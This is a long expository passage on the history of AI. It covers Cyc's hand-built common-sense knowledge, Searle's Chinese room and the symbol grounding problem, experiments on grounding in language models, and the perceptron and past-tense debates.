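Exceptions also arise within a context. Lenat at first gave every assertion a certainty factor, as MYCIN did. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. A difference in the fourth decimal place could decide which rule took precedence. The team switched to treating most assertions as true by default. When assertions conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them, using further assertions about which arguments are more reliable.

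Writing this knowledge down took labor. David Auerbach, in an article excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gives the example "Cats have four legs." Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant might have five, so someone has to write both the rule and its exceptions. Contexts also needed upkeep. In 2010 Jordi Conesa and colleagues found that a trained specialist could take several minutes just to choose the right context for a new assertion. The problem of relevance had moved from the program to the people who maintained it.

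Reasoning also became harder, because with a million default rules a program can almost never check that nothing it knows counts against a conclusion. Lenat gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that followed from its knowledge. The team added special-purpose reasoning programs for common kinds of question, eventually more than a thousand of them. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

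### Forecasts, cost and tests

The 1985 plan for Cyc was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the whole job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to learn mostly by reading.

By 1995 the team had spent about a hundred person-years and entered roughly a million assertions, four times the estimated total. Lenat wrote that the project was approaching the point where Cyc could support machine learning and the understanding of ordinary language, and that he had "very high" hopes for both in the next ten years. He suggested that within a decade Cyc might help a word processor detect when an author had promised to discuss something later but never did.

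Cyc had not started learning on its own by 2005, and it did not do so later. The project had become a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reports that it got its first substantial government contract in 1996. Twenty years later, Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that found patients for clinical studies and explained why it had chosen them. The system was useful, but it needed new medical knowledge, and its work was similar to what ordinary expert systems did.

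Yuxi Liu's history *Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc's total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is 120 times as many rules as Lenat estimated in 1986 and nearly six times as much labor. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached maturity and that Cycorp's secrecy made its abilities hard to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to Lenat's goals, made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that no one had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do.

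The best outside test of Cyc covered only a small part of it. In 2003, three teams in Project Halo, funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered unseen questions like those on the Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Graders marked both the answers and the explanations. Vulcan reported that all three programs did about as well as the median student, and that the encoding cost roughly $10,000 per page. Cycorp's program came last, partly because graders found its explanations long and hard to follow. The other two teams had started without anything like Cyc's store of common sense, so the store gave no visible advantage on this test. But a chemistry exam is an odd way to measure common sense, and Cyc might have done better on questions about everyday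 life.

### What language models showed

Two of Lenat's everyday examples from 1995 were already familiar, a version of Winograd's sentence about fearing violence and Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. In a third, Mary pours water into a kettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her cup. A translator into Japanese needs different words for the cold water and the hot. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a few facts about kettles would find them trivial.

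Large language models now handle the kettle sentence as easily as the other two, without being given axioms about kettles. They also do well on harder questions. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions about everyday objects and people, designed to mislead models that rely on familiar wording. In late 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 42 percent right, compared with 84 percent for a small group of people. A year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76 percent, and much stronger models have come out since.

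These results refute the main premise of the Cyc project, Lenat's belief that machines could not learn much from text until people had supplied a large foundation of knowledge by hand. He was right that simple counts of neighboring words would not be enough. But a large network trained to predict text learns a great deal of common sense without its builders having to write any of it down as rules.

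### Why Cyc fell short

In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method eventually overtakes them by using more computing power. His examples were chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision, where a neural network's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest had changed the field. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe things that Cyc's builders had been describing, such as space and objects.

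Sutton named learning and search as two methods that keep improving with computing power. Search was one of the main methods of symbolic AI, and his chess example, Deep Blue, was a symbolic program. The essay therefore challenges the engineering claim but not the sufficiency claim.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in "A Better Lesson." He pointed out that people had used their own knowledge to design vision networks that would recognize an object wherever it appeared in a picture. He added that these networks needed far more examples than a child does, and that researchers could not count on computing to keep getting cheaper. Brooks was right that people still do a lot of the work, including designing the networks, choosing the data and writing many of the examples that teach a language model to be helpful. His point about built-in knowledge has held up less well. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy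 and colleagues at Google trained a vision network without most of that built-in structure. It did worse than the older design when trained on about a million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million.

Another explanation for Cyc's failure is that logic was the wrong medium. McDermott had argued in 1987 that most useful thinking is not deduction, and Cyc's history gives this some support, since the team kept having to add defaults, contexts and special-purpose programs. But Cyc relied on both formal logic and manual entry, so we can't tell from its failure alone which did more harm.

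In 2021, Peter West and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write millions of statements about everyday cause and effect, such as what a person is likely to want after a given event. A second program then removed the weaker ones. Human judges accepted about 96 percent of the 2.5 million statements that passed the strictest filter, compared with 87 percent of a smaller collection written by people. A machine that had learned from text could therefore produce explicit common-sense knowledge in bulk. But its statements were in ordinary English phrases, so the experiment supports the use of explicit knowledge more than the use of formal logic.

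Defenders of Cyc can also argue that it was underfunded. Its $200 million was spread over some forty years, or about $5 million a year, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 alone had cost more than $100 million. Cyc did have far less money, but ten times as much would have bought perhaps ten times as many assertions, and nobody had shown that Cyc's abilities would grow in step with its size. Language models attracted large sums because each larger model worked noticeably better than the last.

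Lenat came to see the two approaches as complementary. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* describes his hope for a system that would combine Cyc with a language model. In a 2023 paper published shortly before Lenat's death, he and Gary Marcus proposed that Cyc could check a model's statements and supply reasons that a person could trace step by step, while the model suggested new assertions for Cyc. Language models still state falsehoods confidently, so such a check would be useful. But Lenat and Marcus reported no experiment in which a model did better with Cyc than without it. Later systems that gained from an explicit checker have usually done so in subjects like mathematics, where the rules are exact and rarely need exceptions.

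## The Chinese room and the question of what symbols mean

Winograd came to think that SHRDLU had not understood the sentences it answered. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, went further and argued that no program could make a computer understand anything, however well the computer performed.

The main example in Searle (1980), *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He accepted such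 programs as tools for studying the mind.

### The argument and its premises

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. He does not know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that the shapes he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do, but he does not understand any of the Chinese, as he would understand a story in English.

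A decade later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), he set the argument out in premises:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape, without reference to what they mean.
2. Form is not sufficient for meaning.
3. Minds have meaningful contents. A thought about an election is about the election.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Searle still believed that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He thought an artificial mind might be possible, but that it would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, which a program alone could not provide.

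The Chinese room is meant to support premise 2. According to the systems reply, it does not, because the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

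This answer assumes that if a process in someone's head understood Chinese, the person would understand it too. A defender can say that the man's head now contains two systems that hardly communicate, and that questioning the English speaker tells us nothing about the other. Searle considered this version and replied that the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle." But that describes what the man knows, and the dispute is about whether the system knows more. The systems reply therefore weakens the thought experiment as a proof, although it gives no reason to think the system understands.

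By 1990 Searle was calling premise 2 a logical truth. He added that the man could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, while an onlooker took them for stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols themselves would make one interpretation correct. This claim is easy to accept for a few symbols but harder for years of conversation, because there may be no way to read all of it as sensible chess games.

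The robot reply challenges premise 1 as a description of a working machine. If a computer controls a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols are causally connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle answered first that anyone who makes this reply has admitted that symbol manipulation alone is not enough, which is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it. Second, he imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. This second answer is weaker because it again treats the man's ignorance as the robot's.

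### Behavior and neural networks

Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so his argument concerns whether a system understands, not what it can do. Later programs could prove Dreyfus wrong, because he had forecast that digital computers would fail at certain tasks, but no program's performance could refute Searle. His argument does not challenge Newell and Simon's 1976 hypothesis, which concerns intelligent action. It does challenge a stronger claim that Searle reports they made in 1963, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

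Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which cannot digest a pizza. The comparison works only if understanding is like digestion. A program that simulates someone adding two numbers produces a real sum, and many of Searle's opponents think understanding is more like addition.

In a companion article in *Scientific American* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland placed their hopes in brain-like networks instead of traditional programs. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym," a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of the units and connections in a neural network. Together they give correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands the language. He also noted that a serial computer can carry out any computation that a parallel one can, so one man with a rule book could replace the whole gym. The Churchlands suggested that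 a big enough gym might have mental features that no one in it has, just as a brain has features that no single neuron has. Searle accepted that this was possible but denied that computation would be the reason. If his argument works, it works equally well against today's language models, which are programs running on digital computers, so it gives no reason to prefer neural networks to logic.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

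In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a problem that researchers could try to solve. He described trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where unknown characters lead only to other unknown characters. An adult might eventually decode some of it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thought the task was impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position, since its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

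Harnad knew the usual reply, that one only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. He answered that making this connection was nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. His own proposal was a hybrid system with three layers:

- Iconic representations are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. Comparing them lets the system judge how similar two views are.
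- Categorical representations keep only the features that separate horses from everything they might be confused with. A neural network learns these features from examples and feedback, and the system attaches the name "horse" to the result.
- Symbolic representations combine names that already have such a basis. If the system can recognize horses and stripes, "zebra = horse and stripes" lets it identify the first zebra it sees.

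Harnad proposed using neural networks to connect names to objects and a symbol system to combine the names. He would test such a system's behavior by checking whether it could identify and describe the things its symbols referred to. He admitted that even a system that passed might lack subjective meaning, so his problem was narrower than Searle's and easier to make progress on.

### Nilsson's defense

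In a 2007 paper on the status of the physical symbol system hypothesis, Nilsson answered critics who said that its symbols were meaningless. They included Rodney Brooks, whose rival "physical grounding hypothesis" required a system's representations to be connected to the world through sensors and motors. Nilsson replied that Newell and Simon had already required this in 1976, when they defined designation by a system's ability to affect an object or respond to it. The symbol BOX1 in Shakey's memory met this definition because the vision routines updated the sentences about BOX1 from camera images, and the planner used those sentences to plan how Shakey would push the actual box.

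Nilsson was right about the text, and his reply refutes the charge that the hypothesis concerned only symbols cut off from the world. But requiring a connection does not explain how to make one. People had written the routines that linked Shakey's symbol BOX1 to a box, and these worked only in the robot's simplified rooms. Harnad's complaint about connecting symbols "in the right way" therefore still applied to less tidy environments. Searle would not have been satisfied either, since he had already discussed a robot whose symbols designated things in this sense.

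The definition also leaves it unclear whether the connection between a symbol and what it designates can run through people. MYCIN had no direct contact with patients, and doctors would have typed in the laboratory results and carried out its advice. If that indirect connection counts, MYCIN's symbols designated bacteria; otherwise, many well-known symbolic programs did not meet the definition used by symbolic AI's own proponents. Large language models raise the same difficulty, because most of what they contain about the world comes from text that people wrote.

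### Can a model trained on text refer to anything?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it can impersonate one of the people. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes their position as the claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Their prediction about behavior was wrong, since current models can give sensible advice about bear attacks. Their claim about meaning remains because, like Searle's, it does not depend on performance.

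*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out several replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, nobody has perceived a prime number, but text contains many of the relations that give "prime number" its meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. People can talk about the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive, and a model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him for the same reason. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

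In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued that relations among words are not enough to establish what the words refer to, because indefinitely many consistent networks of relations are possible and something has to select the one that fits our world. This is close to Searle's point about chess. In a 2026 summary of the published version, they wrote that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, even through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because that information was useful. They argued that text meets the first condition because people who live in the world write it, and that training a chatbot to give accurate answers can meet the second because accuracy depends on the facts, but they did not claim that such a model understands anything.

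Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their summary, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. The theory therefore seems to imply that the controller refers to temperatures. The theory's defenders can accept this because they don't attribute a mind to either system, but the example shows how weak this sense of reference is.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it. Their diagram of how people acquire knowledge includes an arrow for direct experience of the world, and their diagram of a language model does not. The model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France," and readers supply the connection to Paris. This is accurate for a text-only model, but Floridi and colleagues also deny that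 cameras would be enough, because a digital image is only another representation. The retina also turns light into signals, so they need a further reason why a brain that receives signals is in contact with the world and a computer that receives them is not. They appeal to the richness of bodily experience and to people's responsibility for what they assert, but both seem to come in degrees.

### Experiments on grounding

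Several researchers have looked inside models or tested them for structure that matches the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of color words paired with the three numbers a screen uses to display each color. The model then produced good numbers for color words outside the examples. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in small grids of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the grids. Training on text had given it something like a map of colors and directions, and a few examples were enough to align it with the real ones.

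In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which included notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing in the codes linked the "book" in the scene to the spoken "book". They then compared the probability a network assigned to the spoken word after a note that mentioned the object with the probability it assigned after a note that mentioned something else.

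With a matching note, the spoken word became much easier to predict. Early in training this effect was strongest for words whose two codes often occurred together, but that relationship later weakened while the effect kept growing. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Switching off about seven of them raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it (4.76). The LSTM, an older kind of network, showed almost no effect.

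The "scene" in this experiment was text, and the researchers acknowledge that the result could be described as connecting symbols to other symbols. They found a similar but smaller effect when they replaced the notes with the output of a vision network never trained on words. That version comes closer to what Harnad asked for, but it does not show what a model can get from text alone.

Work on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" more directly addresses models trained on text alone. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their internal representations converge, whether they learn from words or from pictures. In a common test, researchers take a set of captioned pictures and, for each one, find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's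 caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures.

The results of such comparisons are mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend toward greater agreement weakens with newer language models and that the agreement is coarse. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and vision stays far below agreement between two models of the same kind. Similarity scores can also mislead. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so their shared design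 accounted for much of the similarity.

Shared design cannot easily explain the newest result. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) computes a vector that captures how a model's internal activity affects its output. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly converts one model's vectors into another's, including for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's internal activity for one region of an image, that model reported seeing the object the word names there. The same method raised the object's score above almost all others in an image classifier that had never been trained on text.

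The researchers needed some matched words to find that rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a test in which the program gets no matched pairs and has to work out which words go with which pictures from the structure of each set. On 100 kinds of object, the correct name was among the top five guesses up to 56 percent of the time with ordinary language models and 64 percent with a small text model trained by a different method, compared with 5 percent by chance. This is evidence against Searle's suggestion that any interpretation of the symbols is as good as another. It also suggests that the learner in Harnad's example could work out what many of the words mean if given a large pile of unlabeled photographs along with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

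The learner would still need the photographs. A model trained only on text cannot pick out a horse in a field, so it fails Harnad's behavioral test. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad maintains that such models completely lack the grounding that comes from sensing and acting. What they learn also seems incomplete. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Xu and colleagues that found language models poor at judging how strongly a word is associated with particular senses and movements, although a later study improved their judgments considerably with extra training on human ratings.

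Harnad also wrote that the only workable route ran upward from the senses to symbols. Engineers have since succeeded in the other direction. LLaVA, a vision-language model, feeds the output of a vision network into an existing language model through a small connecting network, although the vision network had already learned from captioned pictures. Newer robot models go further and train on images, language and movements together, so some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. The Shakey team had to write a routine for each object, but these systems satisfy Newell and Simon's definition of designation without such hand-written routines. They would not have changed Searle's mind, because he held that cameras and motors add nothing to a program's understanding.

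## Perceptrons, past tenses and the rise of neural networks

When Harnad proposed in 1990 that a neural network should learn to recognize horses, such networks had only recently come back into favor, after most AI researchers had given up on them twenty years earlier. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. Its 400 photocells sent signals through fixed, random wiring to a layer of intermediate units, which fed the output units through connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. When an output was wrong, a simple rule changed the weights of the active connections. Rosenblatt proved that this rule would find weights that gave the right answers if any existed. The publicity was as bold as Simon's forecasts. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which paid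 for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted total, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, is greater than a threshold θ. The unit computes exclusive-or only if its weights and threshold satisfy four inequalities.

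| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w<sub>1</sub> > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w<sub>2</sub> > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> must be greater than θ. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights work.

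A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit that fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit can then give each input a weight of 1 and the extra unit a weight of −2, with a threshold of 0.5. Rosenblatt's machine had intermediate units of this kind, so exclusive-or alone was not beyond it.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert examined how much of a picture the intermediate units must be connected to. They proved that to decide whether a picture contains an odd number of black dots, which is exclusive-or when the picture has only two points, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit connected to every point. They also proved that no perceptron can decide whether a figure is all in one piece if each intermediate unit is connected to only a small patch of the picture, however many units it has. These theorems are correct,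 and they apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights.

Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with several adjustable layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile," and they invited other researchers to confirm or reject it.

### How a conjecture came to be read as a refutation

Many researchers overlooked the difference. According to Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, they took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that AI had to abandon them. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding system and authorities. Specialists did interpret the results differently, and they rewrote the history of the dispute when interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

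Some groups had changed direction before the book came out. Charles Rosen's team at SRI, which had built learning machines called Minos, was already working on Shakey. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had not found a good way to train several layers and had turned to adaptive filters for electrical signals. The book gave researchers a reason to avoid a field that was already losing people.

The dispute was also about money. In *One AI or Many?* (1988, republished by Daily Papert), Papert mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, competing for DARPA's favor. He admits he is not a neutral observer, and that he and Minsky had felt some hostility toward work they thought was wasting money and effort.

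The technical obstacle was real, however. A threshold unit is either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation avoids this by using units whose activity varies smoothly. Paul Werbos described the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986. Their networks solved exclusive-or and other tasks that no single layer could, so Minsky and Papert's conjecture was wrong. This twelve-year delay is some of the best evidence that fashion mattered, since Werbos had already published an answer to the main technical problem.

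### A network that learned past tenses

In the same year, Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged symbolic theories of the mind with a much simpler network. Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed," and eventually "came" again. They also produce past tenses for invented verbs, such as "ricked" for "rick." They cannot have copied these forms from adults, so many linguists concluded that they had learned a rule for adding "-ed." In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to produce the same behavior without storing a rule anywhere.

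Rumelhart and McClelland's network received the sounds of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. It had a fixed number of inputs, but words vary in length, so they divided each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # marking the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. They counted more than 42,000 possible groups in English, too many to give each its own unit, so they used triples of features, such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant," which many words share. This is a distributed representation, in which each word is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many words. Each of the 460 input units was connected to each of the 460 output units, making 211,600 connections.

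All the weights started at zero. On each trial the network compared its output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit was off when it should have been on, its weights from all the active inputs went up by 1; if it was wrongly on, they went down by 1. This was essentially Rosenblatt's rule, applied to a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, the kind whose limits Minsky and Papert had proved.

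The experiment used 506 verbs in three stages:

1. The network went through ten very common verbs ten times. Eight of them were irregular, including "come," "go" and "give."
2. Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 were regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times.
3. They switched off learning and tested the network on 86 rarer verbs that it had never seen, 72 regular and 14 irregular.

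After the first stage the network did well on its ten verbs. When the new verbs were added, forms like "comed" became stronger than the correct irregular forms for about twenty rounds. The network then slowly recovered and finished with almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why. Rumelhart and McClelland gave it 18 patterns, of which 17 followed a rule and one broke it. They first trained it on the exception and a single regular pattern, and it learned both. When they added the other 16 patterns, most of the corrections pushed the weights toward the rule, and the network got the exception wrong. Once it had nearly mastered the regular patterns, the remaining errors came mainly from the exception, and the weights gradually adjusted to fit that as well.

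The full network got more than 90 percent of the features right on the 86 new verbs, and almost 85 percent on the irregular verbs among them. Rumelhart and McClelland also had it build its own answers from the available sounds. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only strong response. The network produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep," and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling," so it had also learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs.

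The network resembled children in ways its designers had not planned. Like preschoolers, it tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, and errors like "camed" became more common relative to errors like "comed" as training went on. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the past-tense rule to the shape of a honeycomb. A simple rule describes the hexagons, but they form when balls of wax press against each other, and the wax does not contain the rule.

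This weakened a standard argument for the necessity claim. If a system without stored rules can produce "comed," a child who says it may not have a stored rule either. But the experiment did not show that children lack such rules, since different mechanisms can lead to the same mistakes.

### Pinker and Prince's rebuttal

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker of MIT and Alan Prince of Brandeis University examined the network over dozens of pages. They called it a tour de force and praised its precise predictions, but concluded that it failed as a theory of how children learn.

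Pinker and Prince first examined the network's training, in which the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 percent in the first stage to 80 percent in the second. The network's performance on irregular verbs fell exactly when this happened. They checked records of four children's speech and found that regular verbs made up about half of the children's vocabulary throughout, with no jump before the errors began. They also looked at plurals. Nearly all common English nouns have regular plurals, so irregular ones never dominate what a child hears, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots." Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated the change in a child's vocabulary, but these records suggest that there was no such change. Their explanation of why children get worse before they get better was therefore probably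 wrong.

The network also made mistakes that no adult would make. It gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour," and it gave no strong response at all for "jump" or "pump." Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct form was among the strong responses for 60 of the 72 new regular verbs. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures in the same results, adding to the other 12 verbs 12 of the 60 for which the network also gave a wrong form as a strong response. They considered 20 of the failures serious. In their view, the network failed because nothing in it represented "any verb stem." A person who knows the rule can add "-ed" to a completely unfamiliar verb, but the network could only build on sound features that had appeared in its training.

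Other objections concerned the encoding. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *algal*, "straight," and *algalgal*, "ramrod straight." Both break down into the same set of five triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip," as easily as to copy it, but no human language forms words that way. Since the network received only sounds, it could not learn that the past tense of "ring" is "rang" but that of "wring" is "wrung."

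The objections were very strong against this network but weaker against networks in general. A different encoding could fix the problem with *algalgal*, and information about meaning could separate "ring" from "wring." The network's lack of a way to represent "any verb stem" was a more general difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn's broader argument against networks appeared in the same issue of the journal *Cognition*.

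Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorize irregular forms and use a rule for the rest. To show that some of the network's successes did not require a network, they sketched a program that forms candidate rules, strengthens those that fit more verbs and lets them compete. Such a program could also produce "speaked" after learning "spoke," which makes it harder to use children's errors as evidence for either side.

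### From verb lists to language models

In the 1990s each side built programs that beat the other's. Charles Ling and Marin Marinov's symbolic learning program handled new verbs better than the networks of the time, but a newer network soon outperformed it. Psychologists looked for other differences between rules and networks. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule should appear suddenly and apply to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning, whereas children learn the regular past tense gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning both influence how people form its past tense. This evidence favors networks over an all-or-nothing rule, but it is less damaging to the program Pinker and Prince had sketched, in which rules gained strength gradually.

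In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) of Johns Hopkins University tried again with a modern network design from machine translation. One part of the network reads a verb one sound at a time, and another writes the past tense the same way, looking back at the input as needed. The network keeps sounds in order and handles words of any length, so the problems with *algalgal* and "silt" disappear. They trained it on 80 percent of a list of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set aside the other 20 percent for checking and testing. They compared it with an existing program that learns explicit rules.

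| Share of past tenses correct | Neural network | Rule-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| New regular verbs | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |

A person who has never heard "threw" would also say "throwed," so the network's low score on new irregular verbs is not a weakness. Nearly all its mistakes on these verbs were regular forms like "throwed," and it never produced blends like "ated." The rule-learning program always favored the regular form, even for irregular verbs it had seen.

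No one changed the mix of verbs during training, and the network did not go through a single childlike phase of errors on all irregular verbs. But individual verbs went back and forth, with "clung" giving way to "clinged" and returning later, as psychologists have observed in children. Kirov and Cotterell did not claim to have reproduced how children learn. They also set aside the question of whether the network had rules, on the grounds that one can call any system that picks up regular patterns rule-governed. Their result therefore answers the complaint that networks cannot learn the past tense, but not the question of what is inside a network that has learned it. (They were also mistaken in writing that the 1986 test used only verbs from the training set, since Rumelhart and McClelland had held back 86.)

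They also compared the network with people's responses to invented verbs such as "rife," whose past tense might be "rifed" or "rofe." The network's probabilities matched people's choices somewhat better than the rule-learning program's scores did. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater checked this in 2019 by training the same network many times from different random starting points. The match with people varied widely from run to run, and when they combined the runs, an older rule-based model fit the human data better. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez turned to German plurals, where no single ending covers most nouns. German speakers often gave unusual-sounding invented nouns one of the less common endings. The network relied on the most common ending instead. English had been an easy test in this respect because its regular past tense is also by far the most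 frequent.

In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a large language model forms words by rules or by similarity to words it has stored. They gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, invented adjectives and measured whether it favored nouns in "-ity" or "-ness." They also fitted two simpler models to GPT-J's training text. One extracted rules, and the other compared each new word with similar stored words. For adjectives whose endings nearly always take the same suffix, the two models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For adjectives whose endings can take either suffix, the similarity model did much better. Even where the pattern was regular, GPT-J's choices depended on how often particular words had occurred in its training text, whereas a general rule would ignore those frequencies.

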